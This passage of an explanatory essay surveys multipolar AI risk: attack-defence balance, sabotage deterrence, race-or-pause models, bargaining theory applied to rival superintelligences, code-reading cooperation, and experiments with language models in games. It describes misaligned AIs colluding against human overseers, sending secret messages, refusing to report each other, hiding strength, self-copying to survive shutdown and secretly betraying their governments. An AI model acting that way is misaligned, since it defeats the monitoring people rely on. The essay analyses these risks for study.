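On average, one and a half of the three AIs are aligned, whether or not their alignment is independent. Whether independence helps people depends on what happens when some of the AIs are aligned and others are not. Independence raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 87.5 per cent if one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity, but lowers it to 12.5 per cent if one misaligned AI is enough to destroy humanity. Three independent AIs are safer than one only if the aligned ones protect people in more than half of the mixed cases.

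The bar is lower if, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, each AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. At least one of ten independent AIs would then be aligned about 65 per cent of the time. People would be better off with ten AIs than with one if the aligned AIs could protect them in more than about 15 per cent of those cases. But there would usually be only one or two aligned AIs against eight or nine misaligned ones.

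Real AIs are unlikely to be fully independent. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Text written by one AI also ends up in the training data of others, which can make them behave alike. If there were a 50 per cent chance that the outcomes for the three AIs in the example were fully correlated, and a 50 per cent chance that they were independent, the probability of at least one aligned AI would be about 69 per cent.

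Developers could make their systems more varied on purpose, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a method that aligns one design may then fail on another.

### Attack and defence in computer networks

A world with both hostile and defending AIs is safer if defence is cheap relative to attack. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of a defender's spending, and it varies by type of weapon.

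Buterin expects defenders to win at cybersecurity in the end, though he acknowledges that many security professionals consider it hopeless. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws. Once everyone has such tools, developers can use them to remove flaws before releasing their software.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe to explain why the balance may change as both sides spend more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in. If attacker and defender each find one at random, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding one the defender hasn't fixed. If each finds 99, the attacker's chance is still 99%, because that is how likely it is to have found the one flaw the defender missed. The defender is safe only if it finds all 100.

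So a better bug-finder may not help defenders until it is almost perfect. The other methods Buterin mentions are more promising. Formal verification proves that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so nobody has to find them one by one. Sandboxing isolates programs from one another, so an attacker needs several flaws in a row instead of one. He wants the same standards for hardware, because even a perfect program is little use on a chip that somebody has tampered with.

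His case is strongest for a few critical systems, such as those that run water and power, where engineers can keep the code short and check it thoroughly. He expects ordinary software to stay buggy, because companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. A hostile AI could still exploit those bugs to steal money, spy on people or find computers to run on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defences will be built before the threats appear, even where defences are possible. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that conversations with other AIs had caused, and why nobody had built one beforehand.

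### Engineered pathogens

Diseases are harder to defend against than hackers, because nobody can patch every human body overnight. Buterin proposes three protections. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air and cut transmission by a factor of 4. Constant testing would let people isolate within hours of infection, cutting it by a factor of 3, and treatments that strengthen the immune system in the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, though Buterin gives a looser range of 10 to 20.

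He claims that this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles, but the claim holds only towards the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out when that number falls below one. A tenfold reduction would leave the number between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. An 18-fold reduction would bring it to between 0.7 and 1, which is just enough.

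An attacker could target the weakest of the three measures. If a new pathogen escaped the tests, the remaining measures would reduce transmission only sixfold, and each carrier of a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three people. PCR, the usual laboratory method, cannot find an unknown virus because it copies only genetic sequences that scientists already know. Buterin therefore wants sensors that read any viral sequence in the air, and he doubts that a pathogen could spread worldwide without such sensors detecting it.

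These defences have to be in place before an attack. Davidson's point that a hostile AI would need years to build its factories is less reassuring here, because an attacker needs only a laboratory to make a pathogen, while the defender has to refit homes, schools and offices. Buterin also leaves out mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. He argues that it could not deliver the sudden, complete victory the scenario describes. Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, but still thinks humanity would be in a grim position if governments and companies already trusted a misaligned superintelligence.

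Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system set up to find them and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is impractical. He wants governments to ensure that the most powerful AIs are always aligned.

### Sabotaging a rival early

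Because defence against a finished superintelligence may fail, a state could try to stop a rival from finishing one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues).

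Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Expecting this should deter every state from trying.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first. But nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger is obvious. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments may disagree about how close a project is. Rendall and colleagues cite several critics of such schemes, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose 2025 article is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't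 work*.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless, particularly while many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That could change if one side's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority. But by the time the threat of sabotage became most believable, it might be too late to carry it out.

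Sabotage would also have to be repeated, since an attack that delays a project by three months must succeed four times a year to stop its progress. A misaligned AI that has already copied itself elsewhere would survive the destruction of its data centre. Lukas Gloor, quoted by Rendall and his co-authors, suggests that such an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world.

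MAIM does not depend on anyone having an aligned AI, which is an advantage if all the leading systems share faults. But the saboteurs might also destroy the most careful project, and with it the best potential defender.

### Pausing instead of racing

Rivals could also agree to stop racing. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state would do better to keep racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, test this with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

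The states' choices depend mainly on C, the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety level of a racing state is s, or 0.85, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. A state will pause even against a racing rival if

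C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, so that q is one half, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Both can agree to pause if C is at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

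In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and his co-authors call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in the world they call Trust, each state will pause if it believes the other will. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each pauses without needing assurance that the other will.

Subversion can arise when one state is clearly ahead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states made the same choice, it will pause once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those values, the laggard races on while the leader is paused.

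Most people would probably consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. So in practice, the question is whether leaders believe such a catastrophe could happen. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is spreading, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but not of how a government would weigh extinction against losing to a rival.

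The model may also overstate the benefits of pausing. It assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and that its superintelligence is certain to be safe if it does, but a real moratorium would not by itself solve alignment. The game ends when one side builds a superintelligence, so the model leaves out the possibility that a second one might defend people against the first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and his co-authors, explains why racing to build the defender first could make things worse. A country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and his co-authors reply that China might attack before the lead was large enough, and that a government that won the race might prefer to keep advancing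 its AI instead. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

They do not think China is clearly racing yet. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. They worry that American talk of a race could start one.

One recommendation is that countries share what they learn about alignment, even with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained from the other losing control of its bombs. A shared alignment method would make AIs more alike, so if it had a hidden flaw they might all fail together. It would still be worth sharing if it improved each AI's chances enough. If three AIs each had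 an independent 50 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 87.5 per cent. A shared method that made all three succeed or fail together would improve on that if it worked more than 87.5 per cent of the time, and whenever it worked there would be no misaligned AI to fight.

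## Would rival superintelligences fight, or make a deal that leaves humans out?

Two rival superintelligences would usually gain more by settling than by fighting, because a war would destroy computers, factories and territory that both want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI deciding whether to attack a second, but they leave out bargaining. A settlement would keep either AI from taking everything, but it might still leave people with nothing.

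### Why rational powers ever fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders still fight when they know that war is destructive. Whatever division of territory a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the destruction. An explanation of a war therefore has to include what kept the two sides from making a deal, as well as why each wanted what the other had.

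Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. By fighting, A can expect p − c_A and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, could fight over resources worth 1 in total, with the winner taking everything. If A would win with probability 0.7 and war would leave each side 0.1 worse off, A can expect 0.6 from fighting and B can expect 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than a war.

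The costs in this formula are fractions of the prize's value. If the prize became ten times as valuable and a war did the same damage, each cost would fall to 0.01 and the range would shrink to between 0.69 and 0.71. Superintelligences competing for the reachable universe (everything a probe leaving now could ever get to) might be in this position. Some deal would still be better than war, but a small mistake about the odds could make them miss it.

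### A rival that will be stronger next year

Now suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.95 next year.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Least that A will accept | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Least that B will accept | 0.20 | 0 |
| Most that B can get from a deal | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Next year B can expect at most 0.15, and perhaps nothing, because by then it would lose more from a war than it could hope to gain. If it fights now, it can expect 0.2. So B attacks unless A can commit itself to a better deal. A would promise B a permanent share of 0.3, since keeping 0.7 is better for A than a war now. But B has no reason to believe the promise, because next year A could break it and take more. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon stresses that B fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even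 if it has no fear of a later attack.

A could try to compensate B in advance. In Fearon's fuller model the two sides divide the prize afresh each year, so the most A can offer is the whole prize in the first year. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, owning the prize permanently is worth ten times as much as owning it for the first year. If B loses the equivalent of one year's whole prize by fighting, attacking now gives it 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Accepting A's best offer gives it 1, because it gets everything for a year and nothing afterwards. The more B cares about the distant future, the worse the offer is for it, and a superintelligence with plans for the next billion years would care a great deal.

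*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to states. Its author thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Countries usually keep treaties partly because others would punish them for cheating, but by definition nobody could punish a country with such an advantage. Its rivals might therefore prefer to go to war before it gained the advantage rather than rely on its goodwill afterward, even if it sincerely offered to share the benefits.

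Peace can also fail when striking first gives an advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A then needs at least 0.7 of what is in dispute to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.35. These shares add up to 1.05, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused wars, but a surprise cyberattack that disabled a rival's data centres could give an AI a larger first-strike advantage than any army had in 1914.

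### Hidden strength and prizes nobody can split

The two sides may also disagree about who is stronger. If A and B each think they would win with probability 0.7, each demands at least 0.6, and no split gives both of them that much. Rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so in principle they could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. But each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army. Fearon explains that the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and that if Japan had revealed how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

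AI makes this worse in one respect. Satellites can show how many data centres a country has, but not which algorithms run inside them.

Some prizes are hard to divide. Fearon's example is the throne of Spain, which two princes cannot both occupy. A payment or a lottery can usually solve this, and Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lot. Rival superintelligences could easily divide galaxies, but they may not be able to divide final control over the weapons on a single planet. The loser of a lottery also has to honour the result while it could still fight. Clifton makes this point in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which applies Fearon's theory to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broadly human or greater abilities.

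Clifton adds a case in which war does not hurt everyone. An AI that wants its rival to suffer, or would rather punish it forever than accept less than it demanded, may refuse every deal. He thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. Milder versions would still narrow the range of acceptable deals, and developers could create them by accident if they reward an AI for beating its opponents instead of for doing well.

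### Reading the other side's code

The main reason to think AIs could avoid wars that humans would fight is that AIs might be able to let rivals inspect their minds, which human leaders cannot do. An AI could let a rival examine a copy of it until the rival understood how strong the AI was and which promises it would keep.

If full disclosure would also reveal a fatal weakness, the two AIs could exchange copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what is needed for a deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies a related method in which an agent reveals its secrets only if the other has committed to an agreement. For example, a government might show its military strength on condition that its rival accepts a fair lottery and does not exploit what it learns.

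The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how reading code can make promises reliable. In his setting, each player writes a program that reads the other player's program before it moves. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
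| A cooperates | 2 each | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | 0 each |

Normally each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Suppose each player instead submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

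A deal that requires identical programs is fragile. Critch (2016) remarks in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a harmless comment to one program would make the other defect, and AIs from rival laboratories would differ far more than that.

A program can get round this by searching for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperating if it finds one. Using a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, Critch and others showed that two such programs will both find the proof and cooperate if they can search long enough proofs, even though each proof seems to depend on the other.

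Other programs simulate their opponent. If both programs always did this, they would run forever, each simulating the other simulating itself. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without simulating a small part of the time, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, when a simulated program cooperates without simulating, and each earlier program copies that cooperation. This method fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others, creating what Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call "a hydra of simulations" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

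Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much the programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They matched eight kinds of program at random and let those with higher scores become more common. When the programs could read each other completely, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. When each program had only a hint about its opponent, cooperation appeared suddenly as the hints became more informative. Programs that required at least 80 per cent confidence before cooperating all defected when the hints removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty, and all cooperated at 48 per cent. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

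Duclaux and colleagues warn about this cooperation. If people have told two AIs to report each other's misbehaviour, cooperating means that neither reports anything. The openness that prevents wars between AIs also makes this collusion easier.

### Making one AI out of two

Two AIs could go further and merge. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess at what the other side is hiding. Companies that merge avoid some of this but then have to manage people who pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that merging would suit AIs better, since they could build a third AI designed from the start to serve both their goals.

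The blogger Scott Alexander later called such a deal a values handshake. In his example, which *Values handshakes* quotes, one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another, built by aliens, wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both calculate that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. A war would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might destroy everything. So they replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

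Merging can be better for both AIs than dividing the territory. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of iron, each good for two paperclips or one thumbtack, and 100 tonnes of brass, each good for one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the AIs split both metals 60–40 and do not trade, the first makes 180 paperclips and the second makes 120 thumbtacks. A merged successor could use all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks, and make 200 of each.

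The AIs would have to define their successor's mix of goals carefully. A successor that values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4 will make only paperclips from any material that suits both equally. The thumbtack AI would need a guaranteed share instead, or a successor that values each additional paperclip less than the last.

A successor also solves the commitment problem from the earlier example, because A no longer exists as a separate power and B no longer depends on its good behaviour next year. But B must not disarm too early. The two could build the successor at a site they both monitor and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step.

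### Why the deal might fail

Today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A rival can copy those numbers and still be unable to prove what the network will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their short programs and real networks, and hope that better tools for understanding networks will help close it. Superintelligences would be better than people at understanding networks, but they would also be harder to understand. Clifton suggests that running resource-intensive simulations of a complex civilisation might be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight.

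An AI also has to know that the code it has read is the code its rival will run. The rival could show it a peaceful program and then run a different one. Inspecting every data centre might solve this on Earth, if neither side has hidden computers.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle. An AI that stops to design a more transparent successor could fall behind a rival that does not. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive war before they are clever enough to inspect one another. If so, Clifton thinks they may be little better than humans at keeping the peace when power is shifting fastest.

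The ability to make binding commitments can cause a war. Suppose two equally strong AIs are dividing something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 0.1 by fighting it, so each expects 0.4 from fighting. Each reasons that the other should accept 0.4 instead of fighting, and irrevocably commits itself to demanding 0.6. If each commits before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.2, which is more than there is to divide, and they go to war.

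Kokotajlo called this rush to commit first a commitment race. In *The Commitment Races problem*, he describes a board game in which a friend vowed to make him lose if he made a certain move. Kokotajlo made the move anyway. He argues that when others can predict an agent's reasoning, the agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further. A very intelligent AI could do something disastrous in its first moments because thinking longer seemed too risky.

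An AI could discourage bullying by sometimes fighting rather than accepting an unfair demand. Suppose an even split is fair, but a rival demands 0.6 of the total. If the rival would get nothing from a fight, the AI could give in slightly less than five-sixths of the time and fight otherwise. The rival could then expect slightly less than 0.5, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than its fair share. Clifton mentions a proposal of this kind by Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of what is fair.

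Another defence is to make a clash less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explores agreements that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining turns out. Two AIs whose demands conflict might agree in advance to simulate the war and accept the result. In the example, each could then expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. Both would have to trust the simulation and abide by its result, and the prospect of a less destructive clash might tempt them to make harsher demands.

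### Who gets to the table

These methods could prevent a war between AIs, but they require abilities that people lack. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that misaligned AIs with different goals would therefore side with each other. They could verify each other's code and build a joint successor. People who had failed to solve alignment could not check whether the successor would serve them. An AI could teach them how, but that would only add another party it had to share the universe with.

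Ruthenis also considers acausal coordination, in which agents cooperate without communicating because each can work out how the other would choose. For example, two criminals who know each other well might give the police the same false alibi without discussing it, while a third they barely know tells a different story and gets caught.

For his main argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, Ruthenis imagines a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often than to the tribe. Each time they meet, they can trade hints, reveal the tribe's scheme and make better offers. Eventually they agree to cheat the tribe. He thinks the weaker party loses because it takes part in fewer of the conversations.

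Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison to European states, which were constantly at war with one another but still divided much of the world among themselves fairly peacefully, often at the expense of their local allies. But Siam stayed independent, partly because Britain and France both preferred to have a buffer between their colonies, though it lost a good deal of territory.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay replies that AIs with random goals are no more loyal to each other than to people. The commenter sees AIs that are partly aligned with humanity as natural allies, as the democracies were in the Second World War. This gives people hope only if some of the AIs care about them at least a little, and a shared flaw in training could mean that none do.

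### Can people stop AIs from colluding?

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that nobody has to hand a large task to a single AI. Several competing systems could propose plans, others could criticise the plans, people could choose one, and specialised systems could carry out and monitor each step.

Drexler says collusion is harder for many different AIs that communicate only through narrow channels, make one decision at a time with no memory of earlier rounds, and know little about their situation. It is also harder when a single refusal would make the plan fail. He argues that good engineering favours these conditions anyway, because developers who want reliable answers would use varied critics and give each system only the information it needs.

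If twenty AIs review a plan and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one exposes it is 64 per cent. If all twenty are copies that behave identically, the chance is only 5 per cent.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such schemes to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children can reward informers from a chest of treasure until the sociopaths can take it. If the AIs' task is to solve alignment, success would permanently end their chance of taking power, so they would look especially hard for a way to collude just before they finished. Yudkowsky and Soares say today's AIs can already send each other secret messages, and think that if people cannot get one AI to do good work, adding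 more is unlikely to help.

Suppose n AIs would share the world equally after a successful takeover and get nothing if it failed. If the chance of success is s, each AI can expect s/n of the world, so it does better by informing on the others if people can reliably give it more than that. With two AIs and a 10 per cent chance of success, the reward has to be worth more than 5 per cent of the world. If success is certain, the reward has to be worth more than half the world with two AIs, but only more than 5 per cent with twenty. This supports Drexler's preference for large numbers of AIs.

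But the informer also has to believe that people will deliver the promised reward, which they couldn't do if the other AIs took over despite the warning. So Drexler's method works best while people can still shut the AIs down. It also assumes that developers control what each system knows and whom it can talk to, which he says is reasonable for systems that answer questions. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model as long-lived agents and lets them message each other creates nearly all the conditions that help collusion. Rival governments would have to take the same precautions, or the least careful of them could release the AIs that the others had kept apart.

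### Could people trade with AIs instead?

Hanson hopes that AIs would respect people's property. In a passage quoted in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees may have few skills to offer, but they can live well where the law protects their savings. If AIs need property law to deal with one another, they may hesitate to undermine it by robbing people.

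Wei Dai's idea that AIs could merge weakens this hope, because merged AIs would no longer need contract law between them. Even if AIs keep such laws, they could agree to exclude humans, as many countries once excluded slaves.

Trade alone does not protect the weaker party. An AI may gain by hiring a person whose work is worth $100 a day. But if it could earn $1,000 a day from the land and energy that support that person, it would gain more by taking the land and energy. People are safe only if the AI would lose more than it gained by doing so, through resistance, retaliation or damage to its reputation with other AIs.

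The bargaining model therefore also applies to people and AIs. Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both of Fearon's main causes of war are especially likely between them. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or see how it reasons, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. An AI's power can also jump suddenly, which puts people in B's position and gives them reason to shut the AI down while they can. The AI knows this, so it has reason to strike first or hide its strength.

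Legal rights might reduce the danger. If AIs could own property and enforce contracts, they would have something to lose by attacking, and people would find it harder to back out of deals with them. But an AI that expects to be strong enough to defeat its makers next year can still break its contracts then.

### When one of the AIs is aligned

The outlook for humans is much better if one of the AIs making the deal is aligned with its creators. In the first example, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and B can get between 0.2 and 0.4 of the prize in a deal. If A is misaligned and B serves humanity, people end up with at least a fifth of the prize, even though their AI would probably lose a war. If both are misaligned, people get nothing from the deal, however they divide the prize.

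An aligned AI may be in a weak bargaining position because it cares about people. A war that kills millions is worse for it than for an AI that only wants paperclips. If B is the aligned AI and its loss from war rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the least it will accept falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A could also threaten to kill people unless B gives up more. Clifton describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal. People would design their AI to respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against them. An extortionist could then make the harmless threat with the same effect, and nobody would die if it carried out the threat.

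*AI 2027* contains a bargain of each kind. In the bad ending, where the United States races ahead, the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart are both misaligned and have different goals. In 2029, amid an arms race that threatens the nuclear balance, the two countries announce a peace treaty that the AIs suggested. The countries agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which runs on tamper-evident chips and is supposed to value both countries' interests. Consensus-1, whose later attack on humanity Buterin disputed, actually serves the goals of the two AIs.

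This is a values handshake. The Chinese AI knows it would lose a war, but it can threaten one that would ruin both sides. It can also threaten to tell the Chinese leadership the truth, which would make a peaceful takeover much harder. Drexler's approach relies on some AI being willing to inform on the others. In this story, the Chinese AI only uses that threat to get a better deal and never has to carry it out.

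In the other ending, the United States slows down and builds an AI called Safer-4, which serves a small committee of officials and company executives. China's DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. The two AIs negotiate another public treaty, but DeepCent-2 secretly agrees to betray its government in return for resources deep in space. The American side gets the rest, including the Earth. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

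People survive in this ending because one of the two AIs negotiating the deal aims to keep them alive. China's leaders are left out of the real deal and lose everything, and how ordinary Chinese people fare depends largely on the committee in America. Both endings assume that the AIs can verify a deal and avoid the kind of commitment race that Kokotajlo himself warned about.

DeepCent-2 takes a large risk by giving up its power now for a reward that will arrive much later, when the American side could easily withhold it. B had the same problem with A's promise. DeepCent-2 might trust an aligned AI that valued keeping promises for their own sake, or an enforcer that both AIs had designed. It would have less reason to trust an AI that obeyed its owners, because the owners could change their minds.

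## What do experiments with existing AI systems show about cooperation and conflict between AIs?

Researchers cannot yet test these predictions on superintelligences, but they have put large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, into games, markets and simulated crises and recorded when the models cooperated, cheated or fought.

### Repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points. If both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. After each round the match ended with a fixed probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament. The language models were told this probability and instructed to maximise their score. Most tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies of each of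 two language models and ten simple programs. After each phase, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. The language models made nearly 32,000 decisions.

Whether cooperation or defection scores higher depends on how soon the match is likely to end. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good. If the match has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average. Always cooperating then scores about 30 points, while always defecting scores about 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If the chance is 75 per cent, the match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, and cooperating scores 4 points against 5.3 for defecting.

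Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played largely in line with this calculation. It cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, but in only 2 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96 per cent of the time in the 75 per cent tournament and was soon eliminated, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. In another tournament, with a 10 per cent chance of ending, these two models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played one another and two simple programs. All three models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time.

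So AIs from competing companies can cooperate without any agreement if they expect to meet again. A superintelligence that could take permanent control with one betrayal would face something closer to the 75 per cent tournament, because its victim could never retaliate. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models. They argue that memorised strategies were of little use because the endings were uncertain and the opponents unfamiliar. Even so, the advice to defect when a match will probably end soon is standard in game theory textbooks, and the models' training data probably included several.

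### Programs that can read each other

The players in those tournaments saw only each other's past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also let players read each other's code, as program equilibrium requires. In each round, two agents running the Chinese model Kimi K2 each wrote a short program to play ten moves of a game. Each program received the other's code as input, and each agent could study its opponent's last program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

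The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen over many generations if types with above-average scores became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could last. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, gaining a point for each coin of their own colour they collect and losing two when the opponent takes one. In this game, the plain score-maximisers displaced all the other types.

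Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the difference comes from how hard it is to write cooperation as code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a few lines are enough for tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A program for the Coin Game also has to account for positions and movement. A treaty between superintelligences would presumably be harder to code than either.

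The same researchers tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They showed models 239 programs for the prisoner's dilemma and asked which would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when scrambled names hid what each part of the code was for. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, but superintelligences would face two obstacles that the experiment left out. Their programs would be longer, and the code they showed each other might not be the code they were running.

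### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, including whether its rival's past actions had matched its words.
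2. It predicted the rival's next action.
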